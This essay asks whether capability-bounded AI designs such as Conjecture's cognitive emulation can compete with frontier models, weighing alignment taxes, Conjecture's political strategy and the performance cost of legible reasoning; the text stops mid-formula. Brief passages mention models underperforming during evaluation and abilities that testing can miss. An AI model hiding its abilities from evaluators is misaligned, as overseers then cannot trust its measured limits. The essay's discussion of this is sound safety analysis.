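# Can capability-bounded AI compete with unbounded frontier systems, and what would get it adopted?

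## What is a capability-bounded AI design, and what would count as competing?

A capability-bounded AI system is one whose developers can state and justify an upper limit on what it can do. A system is unbounded if nobody can justify such a limit. Today's leading models, known as frontier models, are the main example of unbounded systems. Several researchers have proposed building bounded systems instead of ever stronger unbounded ones. The best-known proposal is cognitive emulation (CoEm), which the company Conjecture published in 2023. Conjecture wants to build AI from understandable parts that reproduce human reasoning and stay near human ability. Whether such a system could compete with unbounded ones depends first on how each kind is developed, and partly on economics and politics.

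### How frontier models get their abilities

A frontier model gains its abilities through training rather than explicit programming. Its developers begin with a neural network, a very large set of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During pre-training, they run the network over an immense collection of text, images and other data, often with the task of predicting the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers and reward it for outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and coding, for solutions that a checker can confirm. Finally, they connect the model to tools such as a web browser, and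 to software that lets it plan and act over many steps.

Developers specify a target, such as a low rate of prediction errors, and training settles on whatever weights bring the model closer to it. Nobody specifies that the model should be able to draft a contract or find a hole in a firewall. Developers discover such abilities by testing the model afterwards. They cannot yet identify them by inspecting the weights, because there are billions or trillions of weights and any one ability is spread across many of them.

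Developers can forecast a model's average prediction error well because it falls along a smooth curve as they add computing power and data, a pattern called a scaling law. Particular abilities follow the curve much less closely. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) lists 28 tasks that broke the simple pattern. On some, larger models did worse, and on others the scores jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

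Some of the jumps may come from how researchers score models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that all-or-nothing scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden leap, and that the leap disappears under a smoother measure. The objection is a good one, but it helps developers less than it might seem to, because many of the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into a computer system, are all-or-nothing in practice. Chance also seems to play a part. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes models of identical size that either solve a task reliably or fail at it entirely, depending on the random numbers from which training starts. The experiments used models of at most 410 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so the result may not carry over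 to the frontier. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which researchers were able to extrapolate task accuracy from computing power under controlled conditions, but the trend frequently breaks in realistic settings, where training methods vary.

For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described a new general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic as strikingly capable at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skill arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

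Testing can show that a model has an ability, but it cannot supply the missing limit, because a model may fail a test only because the testers asked in the wrong way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes experiments in which models underperformed during evaluation. So "unbounded" fits even a model with obvious weaknesses, because although it surely has limits, nobody can say with good reason where they are.

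### Cognitive emulation

Conjecture wanted a way of building AI in which understanding comes before capability. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) calls for systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Conjecture uses "emulation" in the computing sense, in which an emulator reproduces what another machine does without copying its circuits. It wanted to emulate thought at the level of logic, not simulate neurons or scan brains. A component may be a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its outputs are what a human mind would logically produce and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background.

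In the post, "Magic" means computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture accepted that useful systems will need some Magic, but its rule was to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it is and why it is there, much as the programming language Rust makes programmers mark any code that gives up the language's memory-safety guarantees. The limit on capability is supposed to come from tracking Magic this way. If developers understand most of the system, and the opaque parts are few and small, they can work out what the whole system can do.

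Conjecture's proposal would then keep the whole system within the range of human ability. Laws, contracts and ordinary supervision all assume rough limits on what a person can do, and people have long experience of how human thinking goes wrong. Conjecture claimed only that societies know the conditions under which humans do tolerably well, not that humans are safe under all conditions. Its test was that if CoEms replaced the humans in any scheme, the scheme should go on working much as before.

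Conjecture also asked for retargetability, meaning that a user can assign the system many different tasks, as an employer can with a worker. This makes a CoEm a general system, not a specialised tool. Conjecture expected designers to achieve this without most of the emotions, values and desires that accompany it in people. That is in tension with the swap test. According to a footnote in the post, social and legal rules take for granted emotional, cultural and self-preserving constraints, among others, and it isn't obvious that the same rules could govern a worker who doesn't fear dismissal or prison.

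The post described the properties of a CoEm but very little of the method. Conjecture held back technical details because, it said, most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. More of the method came out in December 2024.

### Growing by writing programs

In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) set out five phases of work at Conjecture. They complained that developers "grow" AI on data instead of writing it as engineers write software, and so gain capability without understanding. The first two phases supply a platform for running AI programs and a programming language, CTAC, that mixes ordinary instructions with calls to a language model. Phases three and four contain most of the mechanism and concern horizontal scaling (covering more tasks of similar difficulty) and vertical scaling (handling harder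 ones). CoEm itself is the fifth phase and is still distant.

For horizontal scaling, Leahy and Alfour propose a system that extends itself by writing short programs while the underlying model stays the same. A person can read each program, and later programs can call earlier ones. Their example is Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft better tools.

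In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) connected Minecraft to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, without changing the model's weights. In each cycle, GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's inventory, surroundings and past record. The system looks up the five most relevant programs in its library, and GPT-4 writes a new program that can build on them. The game runs the program and returns messages, for instance that the agent needs two more planks to make a stick, or that Minecraft has no acacia axe. GPT-4 uses these messages to revise the code. A second instance of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and, if it did not, suggests what to change. After four rounds without success, the system moves on to another task. If the program passes, the system stores it in the library with a description so that it can find the program again.

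The method worked well for its time. Over 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents Wang and colleagues compared it with. It was the only agent to reach diamond tools, though in only one run out of three. Without the library, its progress tended to level off and it never got to diamonds. The stored programs also transferred to new tasks, which is decent evidence that readable code can hold real skill. Starting in a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager completed all four new tasks in each of three attempts. AutoGPT, another agent, completed none of them by itself, but completed three at least once with Voyager's library.

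Some of Voyager's skill came from the model that wrote its programs, rather than from the programs alone. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with the older GPT-3.5. That gain came from replacing one black box with a stronger one, which is the kind of progress the roadmap is meant to do without.

Leahy and Alfour also criticize the quality of Voyager's library. Some of its programs are sensible, such as "craftChest" and "mineCoalOre". Others have names like "catchFiveFishSafely", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2". A competent programmer would write one mining function and let the user specify the ore, the tool and the quantity. Voyager instead wrote separate programs for particular cases and then produced second versions of them, even though its instructions required GPT-4 to make every function generic and reusable. Each file is easy to read on its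 own, but a library of thousands would not be. The system as a whole would then lose legible reasoning, meaning reasoning in steps that a competent person can read, check and correct. Leahy and Alfour regard this as the central problem of the third phase. They want stricter software engineering, and they want people to review a program before it runs, while it runs, and afterwards from the record of what it did.

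Vertical scaling is harder because some behaviour has to go into the model itself. The roadmap calls for "deliberate teaching", in which developers add one piece of knowledge at a time, check how the model has absorbed and generalised it, and undo the step if the model also learned something unwanted. Ideally they would start from an "empty" language model, one that has learned patterns but no facts. Leahy and Alfour called the whole idea speculative and the empty model too expensive for Conjecture to pursue. They also conceded that nobody can know everything an already trained model contains. Until that changes, people can read the programs in a system on the Voyager pattern but not the model that writes them. Such a system amounts to bounded deployment, the use of an unbounded model inside a workflow that limits its steps, tools or permissions.

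### Bounded AI and the Goldilocks zone

A wider definition does not require human-like thinking. *Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, 2025), written at the research group Convergence Analysis, treats capability as a space with one dimension for each thing a system might be able to do. One region of this space contains the combinations of abilities that would let a system cause a catastrophe nobody could interrupt. A Bounded AI stays below that region. It may have large effects, as long as they stay within a chosen domain and respect certain constraints there.

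Mateusz then supposes a second threshold, above which a system delivers a significant portion of the benefits people expect from superintelligence. He calls the range between the two thresholds the Goldilocks zone. He conjectures that this zone exists and that systems inside it can safely provide the key benefits of superintelligence. Such systems would have "spiked" profiles, strong in the abilities their task requires and weak in the dangerous ones, so each would be useful in some domains and of little use elsewhere. When developers are unsure how close a system is to the zone's upper edge, Mateusz wants them to be able to notice trouble early and stop the system in time.

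His first example is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small clumps of tissue that imitate an organ. The assistant must understand the relevant literature, use search tools, turn what it finds into a search over chemical structures, and design and correct experiments. It must not be good at modelling human psychology, which would help it persuade people, or at computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy outside party, either a human or an automated system that is not AI, assesses the safety of each experiment before it runs. The search favours drugs that resemble ones already tested, and full animal and human trials still follow.

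There is some evidence that developers can make a model strong in one area and weak in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. Mateusz pointed to the unevenness of the models of early 2025, one of which answered doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect noughts and crosses, though he doubted that this would last. The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview are evidence that some abilities are hard to separate. One of Mateusz's examples is a programming agent for which software engineering is a required ability and deliberately planting vulnerabilities is a forbidden one. If training in coding and reasoning also improves a model's skill at attack, developers may not be able to build that agent. Mateusz uses the term "high-risk domain" for a domain in which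 useful abilities are hard to disentangle from harmful ones, and he considers such domains common. He leaves open whether the Goldilocks zone exists at all.

### Three limits that people run together

Human-level ability, legible reasoning and a restricted domain are separate limits, and a system can have any of them without the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only a restricted domain. Mateusz cites it as an existing Bounded AI. No unaided person could match its predictions, and nobody can follow the workings of its neural network step by step, so only its restricted domain keeps it safe. Even whether that domain counts as restricted depends on the definition, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to many other problems about molecules.

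CoEm requires both human-level ability and legible reasoning, but doesn't restrict the domain. A pocket calculator is entirely legible but superhuman at arithmetic, while a human expert has human-level ability in many domains but often cannot explain a good hunch.

"Human-level" is also ambiguous, because a system might think no better than a competent person but do so a hundred times faster, or run as a hundred thousand copies. Mateusz counts speed and numbers as routes to superintelligence alongside quality of thought. Conjecture's 2023 post sets no separate limit on either, which matters a good deal for how much of a competitive disadvantage the human ceiling would be.

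### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for whatever a safer design gives up in performance, money or time compared with the best design that ignores safety. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* traces the idea to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with popularising the term. In a 2020 talk, summarised in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or help with coordination, and reducing it through technical work. According to LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry, there would be no reason to deploy an unsafe system if the tax were zero, while at the maximum tax the safe system would be useless and the choice would be between an unsafe system and none.

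Jan Leike, who led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. A development tax is the extra effort and expense of making the model safe. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, Leike roughly guessed that this was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is a delay in releasing the model. Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing the safer model needs, when in use, to recover the lost performance. If it has to answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%.

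Leike had in mind a safer version of roughly the same model, but comparing bounded and unbounded systems requires a division that tracks the gap between them as the unbounded systems improve. R(t) denotes the capability of the best unbounded system at time t.

- A **ceiling cost** arises when the bounded system stops at a fixed level H. Once rivals have passed H the loss is R(t) − H, and it grows for as long as they improve.
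- A **proportional cost** is a fixed share p of performance or price. In the case of performance, the bounded system reaches (1 − p) × R(t) and improves along with its rivals.
- A **lag cost** is a delay of length L. The bounded system has today the capability its rivals had then, R(t − L), and it reaches every level eventually.

Leike's measure suits a proportional disadvantage, and his time-to-deployment tax covers a delay, but neither covers a ceiling. If a design limits a system to human ability, no amount of extra computing can close the gap, so the percentage has no finite value. CoEm could have all three disadvantages. Its ability is capped at the human range, working in readable steps may take more computing for each task, and Conjecture called its own approach the slower path.

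### What competing could mean

How much each of these disadvantages matters depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes performance, cost and date competitiveness, and sketches futures in which different ones decide the outcome.

Competing can mean winning buyers. In Kokotajlo's slow scenario, AI agents come to dominate the world economy over several decades, and the most popular designs are those with the best combination of performance and price. Small proportional disadvantages add up in such a market. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch easily. He mentioned OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less widely, though he added that the products differed in other ways. A design with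 a capability ceiling, by contrast, loses only the buyers who need capabilities above it.

Competing can also mean matching strategic power. Kokotajlo imagines several factions manoeuvring against one another for almost a decade, until the one with the better strategy defeats richer rivals. In that contest, having the most capable AI advisers matters far more than having cheap ones. A government whose AI advisers were limited to human level would be in trouble if its opponent's were not, even if the limited systems satisfied many ordinary customers.

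Competing can also mean arriving in time. In the fastest of Kokotajlo's scenarios, some level of performance sets off very rapid gains within a single project, and whichever project gets there first controls what follows. A project whose system is twice as capable at half the price, but takes 100 days longer to build, loses. A bounded system could still matter in such a world if it did something useful before the threshold. In 2023, Conjecture said it hoped to use CoEms in this way, to speed up research on making stronger AI safe. Leike argued that a tenfold or even hundredfold performance tax could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research, depending on how much work they have to do, because they do not compete for customers, but that delay would still hurt. Mateusz would give a Bounded AI only the subtasks that humans can reliably check, because people understand the field too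 poorly to set limits for the whole job.

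## Did the proposers of cognitive emulation expect it to compete?

When Conjecture published its cognitive emulation proposal in February 2023, it conceded that the approach was slower and did not claim that it would match unbounded systems. A former intern later explained that the plan relied on governments to hold rivals back. By the end of 2024 Conjecture was promising economically valuable systems, though on a similar political condition. In March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the company was closing.

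### A slower path

Conjecture described its approach as a slower way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, and defended it on safety grounds. A footnote compared the approach to Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and needed a lot of specialised human work. It compared the other route to AGI to DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and which Conjecture called simpler, in a sense, and far stronger.

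Deep Blue took more labour and also played worse, so the comparison suggests that cognitive emulation would perform worse as well as take longer to build. A footnote is weak evidence, but Conjecture didn't estimate either disadvantage or argue that they would be small.

The delay mattered because Conjecture hoped to end what it called the acute risk period before anyone deployed the first AGI, so its slower route had to produce something useful before the faster routes reached AGI. This could happen if CoEms were useful well short of the frontier, and Conjecture did expect human-level systems to speed up alignment research enormously. It could also happen if somebody slowed the rivals down. Conjecture urged researchers to learn all they could from existing systems before pushing capabilities further, but this would gain time only if its competitors did the same, and the post contained no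 plan for getting them to do so.

### The questions readers asked

One reader asked Conjecture whether its system would be competitive with end-to-end deep learning, in which a neural network learns a whole task from data. The reader also asked whether Conjecture expected users to prefer the system if it was competitive, and how it would get adopted if it wasn't. The reader wondered whether the idea was that lawmakers would come to understand the alignment problem and ban everything built end to end. The same reader asked whether Conjecture thought everyone should take this path or only that someone should. This matters because the system would have to beat other companies' products to replace the whole industry's methods, but not to be worthwhile as one company's research bet.

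On 9 March 2023, Akash Wasil, Nicholas Kees and a colleague published *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, a list they had put together over a few hours of discussion. They asked whether Conjecture believed CoEm was competitive with approaches that rely on Magic, Conjecture's word for computation nobody understands. They also asked whether the plan worked only with ambitious global coordination, such as governments forbidding developers to use Magic in training. Their other questions included how many technical researchers Conjecture had, what share of its alignment work would go into CoEm, and what a single CoEm experiment would look like.

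They also doubted that understanding a system would be enough to bound its capabilities. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. One of the three argued that people and advanced AIs can both, in principle, carry out any computation, so what matters is whether a system can do a task in reasonable time with few enough errors. Forecasting how those errors fall with experience seemed about as hard for an understandable system as for an opaque one.

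If that is right, a CoEm that learns on the job could be at a disadvantage against unbounded systems because it has to be understandable, and still have no justified upper limit on its capabilities. Designers might avoid this by freezing the system, or by letting it grow only through programs that people review, which is close to what Leahy and his colleague Gabriel Alfour proposed in their 2024 roadmap. But review takes time, and rivals who skip it will learn faster.

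Conjecture replied that it had been collecting questions and planned to answer them in a follow-up post within a couple of weeks. A commenter on *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal* later asked whether the answers were still coming and got no reply there. Leahy said more about CoEm in an interview that spring, and the roadmap, published 21 months after the promise, described more of the method.

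### Too late, too old-fashioned and too vague

A reader of Conjecture's post objected that the project had started too late. The reader argued that building a competitive AGI from scratch, even one five years behind the best, requires starting much earlier. They thought the project would have been attractive seven years before, but that in 2023 it needed "huge miracles" to finish in time.

Someone replied that a project can start late and still catch up, citing the sequencing of the human genome. The first sequencing project took about ten years, and a competitor that started nearly seven years in, with a completely different technology, finished at about the same time. But that competitor had the faster method, and Conjecture had said that its own method was the slower one. The genome also stayed the same length during the race, whereas the best AI systems keep improving.

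Another reader liked the approach but thought it would arrive too late, guessing that the work would take 10 to 15 years and that ordinary machine learning would become catastrophically dangerous in about five. The reader estimated that finishing in two or three years would require hundreds or thousands of people and hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, while Conjecture seemed to have a handful of people and a few million dollars. These estimates are a poor guide to what CoEm would require, because the reader had in mind a system modelled on the circuits of the brain, and Conjecture had said that it did not want to simulate neurons. The reader's conclusion is better supported. If the safe route is slower than the dangerous one, somebody has to delay the dangerous one, and Conjecture's failure to discuss this in its proposal was a real omission.

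One sceptic thought a CoEm would be harder to build than any other AGI, because it resembled what researchers had tried before deep learning. Those efforts had failed, and researchers succeeded only when they accepted Magic. The objection has some force, but Conjecture did not propose to write everything by hand. It allowed neural networks as components, provided that developers kept track of them. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, shows that such a mixture can work. It doesn't fully answer the sceptic, though, because much of its skill came from the language model that wrote its programs, and developers can say less about a system's limits the more it relies on an opaque component.

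The same sceptic also argued that CoEms would probably arrive too late to help much with alignment research. The sceptic thought that an AGI good enough to help much would probably be only a little weaker than a dangerous one, and that another company would probably build one first. Researchers could then use that system or wait for CoEms to catch up, but the sceptic expected dangerous AGI to arrive before they did. The argument depends on the gap between helpful and dangerous AGI being small, and the sceptic supported that only with intuition. If much of alignment research could be done by a competent but unexceptional researcher, CoEms could be useful well before AI reaches a dangerous level. The sceptic conceded that CoEm might still be the best idea available if all the others were worse.

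Several readers complained that they had too little to assess. One regarded the proposal as a list of desirable properties and could not see why CoEm would be competitive or why others would adopt it. Another called it a wish. Conjecture may have been sensible to keep the technical details secret, but this made it very hard for outsiders to judge whether CoEm would be competitive, because they couldn't estimate the alignment tax of a design they hadn't seen.

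People also disagreed about whether a small company should attempt this at all. One reader said the announcement had massively lowered their expectations of Conjecture, because small organisations do most good by producing parts that others can attach to their own systems, and CoEm would have an effect only if Conjecture were extraordinarily successful. Someone replied that nobody knows how to solve alignment, so an unusual idea that isn't obviously bad is welcome, and that researchers neglect projects with a high chance of achieving nothing and a small chance of achieving a great deal. That is a decent defence of CoEm as research, but it gives no reason to think a customer would buy a CoEm system.

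A reader sympathetic to CoEm suggested that Conjecture study why Microsoft had recently released the chatbot known as Sydney, and what it would have taken for the company to release a CoEm instead. The reader thought better research would be only part of the answer. Conjecture would also have to interview the people who made such decisions, learn what they needed, and show that CoEms met those needs better. This advice assumed that a CoEm could beat other systems on criteria that buyers already cared about.

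A later commenter saw little commercial value in cognitive emulation, arguing that a single human-level system running at human speed does what an employer can already get by hiring someone, while a thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system, with new dangers. The argument about the single system overlooks that software doing one employee's work could still be much cheaper than the employee. It is stronger as a point about strategy, since one more ordinary worker does not protect anybody from a superintelligence.

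Conjecture had said that people have long experience of building broadly safe and beneficial systems out of humans. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, replied that people cannot even build companies whose leaders refrain from racing one another to develop AI, and noted that Conjecture itself had complained about the race. Replacing the employees of such companies with CoEms would not change the race.

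### Competitiveness as a political matter

The clearest answer to the question about rivals, and the best available evidence of what Conjecture had in mind, is an account by Alexandre Variengien, who was an intern there in the summer of 2023. He first wrote it for himself, as an exercise in describing the company's view in a way its holders would accept. He published a revised version in February 2024, after members of Conjecture commented on a draft. It was not an official statement, and Variengien said that he did not necessarily agree with all of it. He said he was describing the thinking behind the company's strategic decisions, and that most of its employees did not necessarily share that thinking.

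According to Variengien, most safety researchers either do very speculative work or design measures that AI companies can attach to the models they already plan to build. The second group tries to keep the alignment tax low, because otherwise no company would use its work. CoEm dropped this requirement. Its proponents assumed that they would control how advanced AI was built, so they could accept a large tax. In a reply to a reader, Variengien wrote that this control would require international governance advanced enough to dictate how developers build AI, and enforcement strong enough to stop anyone from building a competitive but unsafe system somewhere else.

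A simple inequality shows how much this changes. Let T be the alignment tax in money, B the benefit that a developer itself gets from the safer design, q the chance that a government catches a developer using the unsafe one, and F the penalty. A developer who cares only about its own returns will choose the safer design if

T < B + qF.

Most alignment researchers try to lower T, but on Variengien's account, Conjecture hoped for a world in which qF was so large that T hardly mattered. In that world, engineers would not have to make cognitive emulation competitive, because governments would ban the alternative and enforce the ban.

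The ceiling cost makes this harder, because the plan depends heavily on how completely the ban is enforced. If some developers evade the ban and keep improving, T grows and the penalties have to grow with it. If enforcement works everywhere, the rivals stop improving and T stays the same.

It also made Conjecture's immediate technical task more modest. Variengien described boundedness as a matter of degree. Developers make a system more bounded each time they move some of its reasoning from a language model into small steps that people can verify, or replace its largest model with a smaller one. In the short term, Conjecture wanted only to show that this could be done. He knew of only a few other proposals that relaxed the same constraints, among them the researcher Davidad's Open Agency Architecture and the work of Max Tegmark and colleagues on provably safe AGI.

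Variengien called the political side of the strategy "triggering a narrative bifurcation". He reasoned that people in a group seldom compare their course with the alternatives and instead do whatever the group treats as normal. A researcher who makes AI more powerful, for example, goes to work each morning without deciding again whether to do it. He thought AI companies had made one future seem normal, in which AI systems are ever larger black boxes with safety measures added afterwards. Even people who feared the outcome mostly argued about how much safety to add. Conjecture wanted to present a second future, in which safety governed how AI was built from the start, so that politicians and the public would see the first as a choice they could refuse.

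This explains why Conjecture, even though it was a safety company, was wary of organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Even if the tests made the models somewhat safer, they might persuade people that the default path was safe enough. Conjecture's public conduct also fits this account. In March 2023, a month after the CoEm post, Leahy signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Conjecture also proposed a centralised international project for developing advanced AI, and Leahy campaigned with the nonprofit ControlAI for governments to impose a pause.

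Variengien listed precedents for such government action, including the international ban on research into human cloning, American control of nuclear research during the Second World War, and the COVID-19 lockdowns. These show that governments can act drastically and fast, but they are weaker evidence that governments would permanently give up a technology with an enormous market. Human cloning had no comparable market, the nuclear controls served a state that was building the bomb, and the lockdowns were temporary.

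One reader of Variengien's account objected that even if the great majority of companies moved to interpretable AI, a few would go on building black boxes, and the reader could not see how CoEms would ever be as powerful. Variengien replied by pointing to the assumption about enforcement. That reply is consistent, but it makes the whole plan depend on enforcement, which was the part Conjecture was least able to bring about by itself. Another critic warned that a combative company might cut itself off from the mainstream until people ignored it, and argued that a minority with unusually pessimistic views should be slow to act alone. Variengien also thought isolation was Conjecture's most important challenge. Conjecture needed governments to outlaw its rivals' methods, so it needed more allies than a company that was only trying to build a better product.

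### The roadmap of 2024

Leahy and Alfour made a more commercial case in their December 2024 roadmap. They promised economically valuable systems, built as software that people can read and maintain. They also assumed that society would not go straight for superintelligence.

These claims are compatible. A company automating its accounts may prefer a system that its staff can inspect and repair, even if a far more capable one exists. Such a system could sell well as ordinary business software. It would be no match for a superintelligence, but the roadmap's assumption excludes that contest. Leahy and Alfour were therefore more optimistic than the 2023 post about winning customers, but not about winning a race.

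The platform and the CTAC language from the roadmap's early phases were the parts Conjecture could sell soon, but they were also the parts least like a CoEm. Programs written in CTAC rely on unbounded language models, which makes them a form of bounded deployment. They can improve whenever somebody releases a better model, so they largely avoid the ceiling cost. But competitors can also build readable workflows around the same models, and then Conjecture's advantage would have to come from the quality of its tools.

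### What happened to the company

Conjecture was a business from the beginning. According to Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), the company formed in March 2022 with three founders and five early employees, and spent its first months hiring, exploring research agendas and raising investment. By June 2023 it had at least 22 employees. When the CoEm post appeared, a reader who was puzzled that the company was run for profit asked whether it intended to sell the models themselves or the ability to align them. Investors generally want revenue within a few years, so Conjecture needed something to sell long before a CoEm was ready.

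Leahy wrote in a March 2026 retrospective that Conjecture was winding down. He became US director of ControlAI, a group he had previously advised, which works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

The company's closure is weak evidence about whether its design for bounded AI could work. Only 15 months earlier, in the roadmap, CoEm was still a distant goal and deliberate teaching a speculative idea. The design may have been unworkable, but the company closed too early to show that.

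A lack of money could explain the closure without any technical failure. Conjecture was tiny compared with the companies it hoped to displace, and it had already given up the "empty" language model as too expensive. If investors were unwilling to fund the later phases, that would be some evidence about voluntary adoption, though they might have been judging the team, the sales or the wait more than the idea of a capability limit. Conjecture could also have closed for the same ordinary reasons as other young software companies.

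Leahy's next job suggests another explanation. Someone who believed that bounded AI would become viable only after governments restrained its rivals might sensibly campaign for restraint first and build the product later. Variengien wrote that working through Conjecture's strategy had convinced him that technical work was much less important than he had thought. But a founder who had lost faith in CoEm and still feared superintelligence might have taken the same job.

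Researchers would learn much more from a direct comparison than from the company's fate. They could give the same tasks to a system that reasons in readable steps and to one that doesn't, then measure how much worse the first performs and how much more it costs to run.

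## What does human-legible reasoning cost in performance?

Nobody has built a complete cognitive emulation to test, but researchers have measured the performance and computing penalties of several of its ingredients. These range from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computing power. Most of the variation comes from differences in what people are supposed to be able to read. Getting a model to write an answer that people can check carries a much smaller penalty than making its inner workings intelligible.

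### Where legibility is often free

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds the most optimistic view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argued that designers should build interpretable models rather than build opaque ones and explain them afterward, and that they often lose little accuracy by doing so when the data come as a table with meaningful columns. For such data, a short list of rules or a simple points score often predicts about as well as a neural network.

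Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her colleagues wrote that this rule would probably keep black boxes out of nearly all such decisions. If they are right, the alignment tax in these cases is close to zero.

This probably does not carry over to language. A table column headed "income" or "previous convictions" is already a concept people understand, because somebody chose to record it. A language model receives text as fragments of words, which mean little individually, and has to form its own concepts before it can predict well. Tables also tend to hold limited information. Whether a borrower repays a loan depends on many things that no column records, such as a future illness, so a complex model soon runs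 out of patterns to find. Language models have kept improving as they have grown, which suggests that text contains far more patterns. Rudin's case is not limited to tables, since her examples include computer vision, where the input is raw pixels. But classifying images is a much narrower task than writing software or a legal argument.

### Making the wiring simple enough to follow

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tested how much ability a language model loses when its designers simplify its internal connections. In an ordinary, or dense, model, almost every weight is in use and each neuron connects to many others. The researchers instead kept only the largest weights after each training step and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until, in the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained.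 A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread one concept across many parts of the model.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 small tests, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each test, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

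The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, another registers which kind it is, and a later part of the model copies that information to the point where the quotation has to close. Gao and colleagues used a similar understanding of the circuit that counts nested brackets to predict a failure. The model averages over all the text so far, so they expected it to lose count in a very long list. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Developers of a capability-bounded system need this kind of knowledge to predict where it will fail and why.

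Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Hardware is a large part of the problem, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second this way and about 60 trillion otherwise. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so the chip must either waste its fast circuits on the zeros or use its slower ones. Gao and colleagues thought better software could improve efficiency a lot, but they concluded that sparse models of this kind can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

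It may help to convert such a multiple into a delay. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computing power behind the best models grows fourfold every year. A developer who has the same budget as its rivals, but needs k times as much computing for the same ability, trails them by

L = ln k / ln 4 years.

On these assumptions, training would lag by 3.3 years when k is 100 and 5.0 years when k is 1,000. The cost of running the model is a bigger commercial problem, because customers would pay the multiple on every answer, however long the developer waited.

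Making the model larger partly eases the tradeoff between legibility and capability. If the total number of weights stays the same, erasing more of them makes the circuits smaller and the model less capable. But if the model grows while the number of remaining weights stays the same, both legibility and capability improve, because training has more choice about where to put the connections. Gao and colleagues had trouble getting beyond tens of millions of remaining weights while keeping the circuits readable. They hoped the method might eventually reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, but thought it unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

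Even the readability is limited. The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose tasks whose circuits looked simple. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread across several components. Gao and colleagues also suggested that more capable models may do complex things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". If so, a developer who insists on full legibility faces a limit on capability that more computing can't remove.

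*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights, partly in one of Gao and colleagues' models. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, and the weights set to zero need no explanation. This strengthens the case that sparse models are legible, but it doesn't make them more efficient.

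### Predicting through named concepts

The company Guide Labs settles for a looser kind of legibility and reports a much smaller cost. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a "concept module", a bottleneck through which every prediction has to pass. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden state h, and predicts the next word directly from that. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces h with a sum:

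h̄ = k̂ + û + ε.

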